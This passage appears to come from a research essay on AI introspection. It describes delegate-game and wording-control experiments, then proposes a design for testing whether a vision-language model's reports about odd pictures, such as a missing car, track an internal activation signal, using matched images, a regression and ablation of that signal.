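The models also differed in how willing they were to delegate. Nearly all of OpenAI's models were reluctant, and some models hesitated to pass on questions even when the teammate had never been wrong. The opt-out test avoids self-reports, but its results still depend on each model's criterion for delegating.

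A second game controls for the effect of wording. Ackerman told models that their earlier answer had been wrong, without showing it to them, and asked for a different one. A model that knew what it would have said could avoid repeating it. Since any change of wording can change an answer, he also ran a neutral version, in which he told models that the earlier response was "lost in transmission", and counted only the changes beyond those in the neutral version. Several models changed their answers more often in the main version, but the increase was at most about half of what perfect self-knowledge would allow.

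Researchers could adapt the Delegate Game to odd inputs without asking the model about anomalies. The model would see a picture and a question about it, and choose between answering and passing the question to a colleague with a known record. If it passes on more questions when they are about a car that is not in the picture, the anomaly affects its decision. This would test whether the model uses the anomaly rather than whether it reports it, and could help to interpret cases where a model doesn't mention one. A model that delegates the question about the missing car, but never mentions that the car is missing when it has to answer, has made some use of the anomaly without reporting it.

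### A design for ordinary odd inputs

Researchers could combine these controls to test whether a model's reports about odd pictures depend on an internal signal. For example, they could show the model street scenes and ask, "What colour is the car?"

Each odd picture should have an ordinary counterpart that is as similar as possible. A tester could edit the car out of one copy of a scene and a lamp post out of the other, so that both copies contain traces of editing but only one lacks the car that the question presupposes. Some of the ordinary pictures should also be taken at night, to control for darkness.

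The first question should not mention oddities, and it should allow a full-sentence answer. A follow-up question, such as whether anything about the picture was unusual, can come after that answer, as it did for the people who missed the gorilla. Half of the follow-ups should instead ask whether everything was normal, so that a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't look like detection.

The oddity should also vary in degree. The researchers could fade the car into the background in ten steps, which would give them many pictures that the model reports as odd only some of the time. Pictures that it always or never reports as odd can't show whether reports vary with the signal.

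For every picture, the researchers record the strength of the signal and whether the model reported a problem. They should choose the signal beforehand, on different pictures and without looking at the reports, because otherwise they may just find whatever makes the model say "there is no car". They also need an observer who sees only the picture and the question, such as a separate classifier or a different model, and who rates how odd the pairing is. They can then fit

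log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × fading + b₂ × observer's rating + b₃ × signal

where p is the probability of a report. If b₃ is positive, the model reports more often when the signal is stronger, even among pictures that are equally faded and look equally odd to the observer.

This still falls short of privileged access. Unlike text accompanied by an injection, an ordinary picture determines all of the model's activations, so an observer with enough computing power could run a copy of the model and predict its signal perfectly. Song and colleagues (2025), whose criterion Singh and colleagues discuss, therefore compare a model only with observers that use no more computation than it does. One practical version would test whether a model's reports follow its own signal more closely than they follow the corresponding signal in another model of similar size.

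The last step is to change the signal while the picture stays the same. If u is the signal's direction, with length 1, and m is the average strength of the signal on ordinary pictures, the researchers can replace each activation vector h with

h′ = h + (m − h · u)u

If the signal has a strength of 5 on a faded car and averages 1 on ordinary pictures, this subtracts 4u from h and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If the share of odd pictures the model reports then falls from 60% to 20%, but stays near 60% when the researchers instead alter another direction with the same effect on the output, most of the reports depend on the signal. Adding the signal to ordinary pictures should also produce false reports. The researchers would have to check that the model can still describe the scene and output "there is no car" when someone tells it so, because the change might have damaged its ability to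 process images or produce text.

If disabling the signal didn't make reports less frequent, they might still depend on it, because later layers sometimes compensate for a part of the network that researchers have disabled. Ferrara mentions this as a difficulty for his own controls. A new probe on those later layers would show whether the information had survived.

Researchers have carried out every step of this design somewhere, though often in a different setting:

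| Step | Published examples |
|---|---|
| Matched ordinary inputs | Yang and Wang's pairs of mechanics problems; Shin's chest images with and without an added object |
| Wording that doesn't mention oddities | Hong and Quan's questions about black pictures; Yang and Wang's problems |
| Degrees of oddity | *Lost in Read-out*, for damaged photos; Ferrara, for altered activations |
| Signal and report for each input | Hong and Quan's study of black pictures |
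| Observer who sees only the input | Singh and colleagues' classifiers; Ahmed and colleagues' comparison with SigLIP |
| Removing the signal | Ferrando and colleagues, for unknown names; Zou and colleagues, for injections |

None of these studies combines all the steps for ordinary out-of-distribution inputs. Hong and Quan come closest for images, but their anomaly score nearly measures the report itself, and they didn't change the signal. Ferrando and colleagues did change an internal signal, but they counted refusals, and a model can refuse a question without mentioning that the name is unfamiliar.
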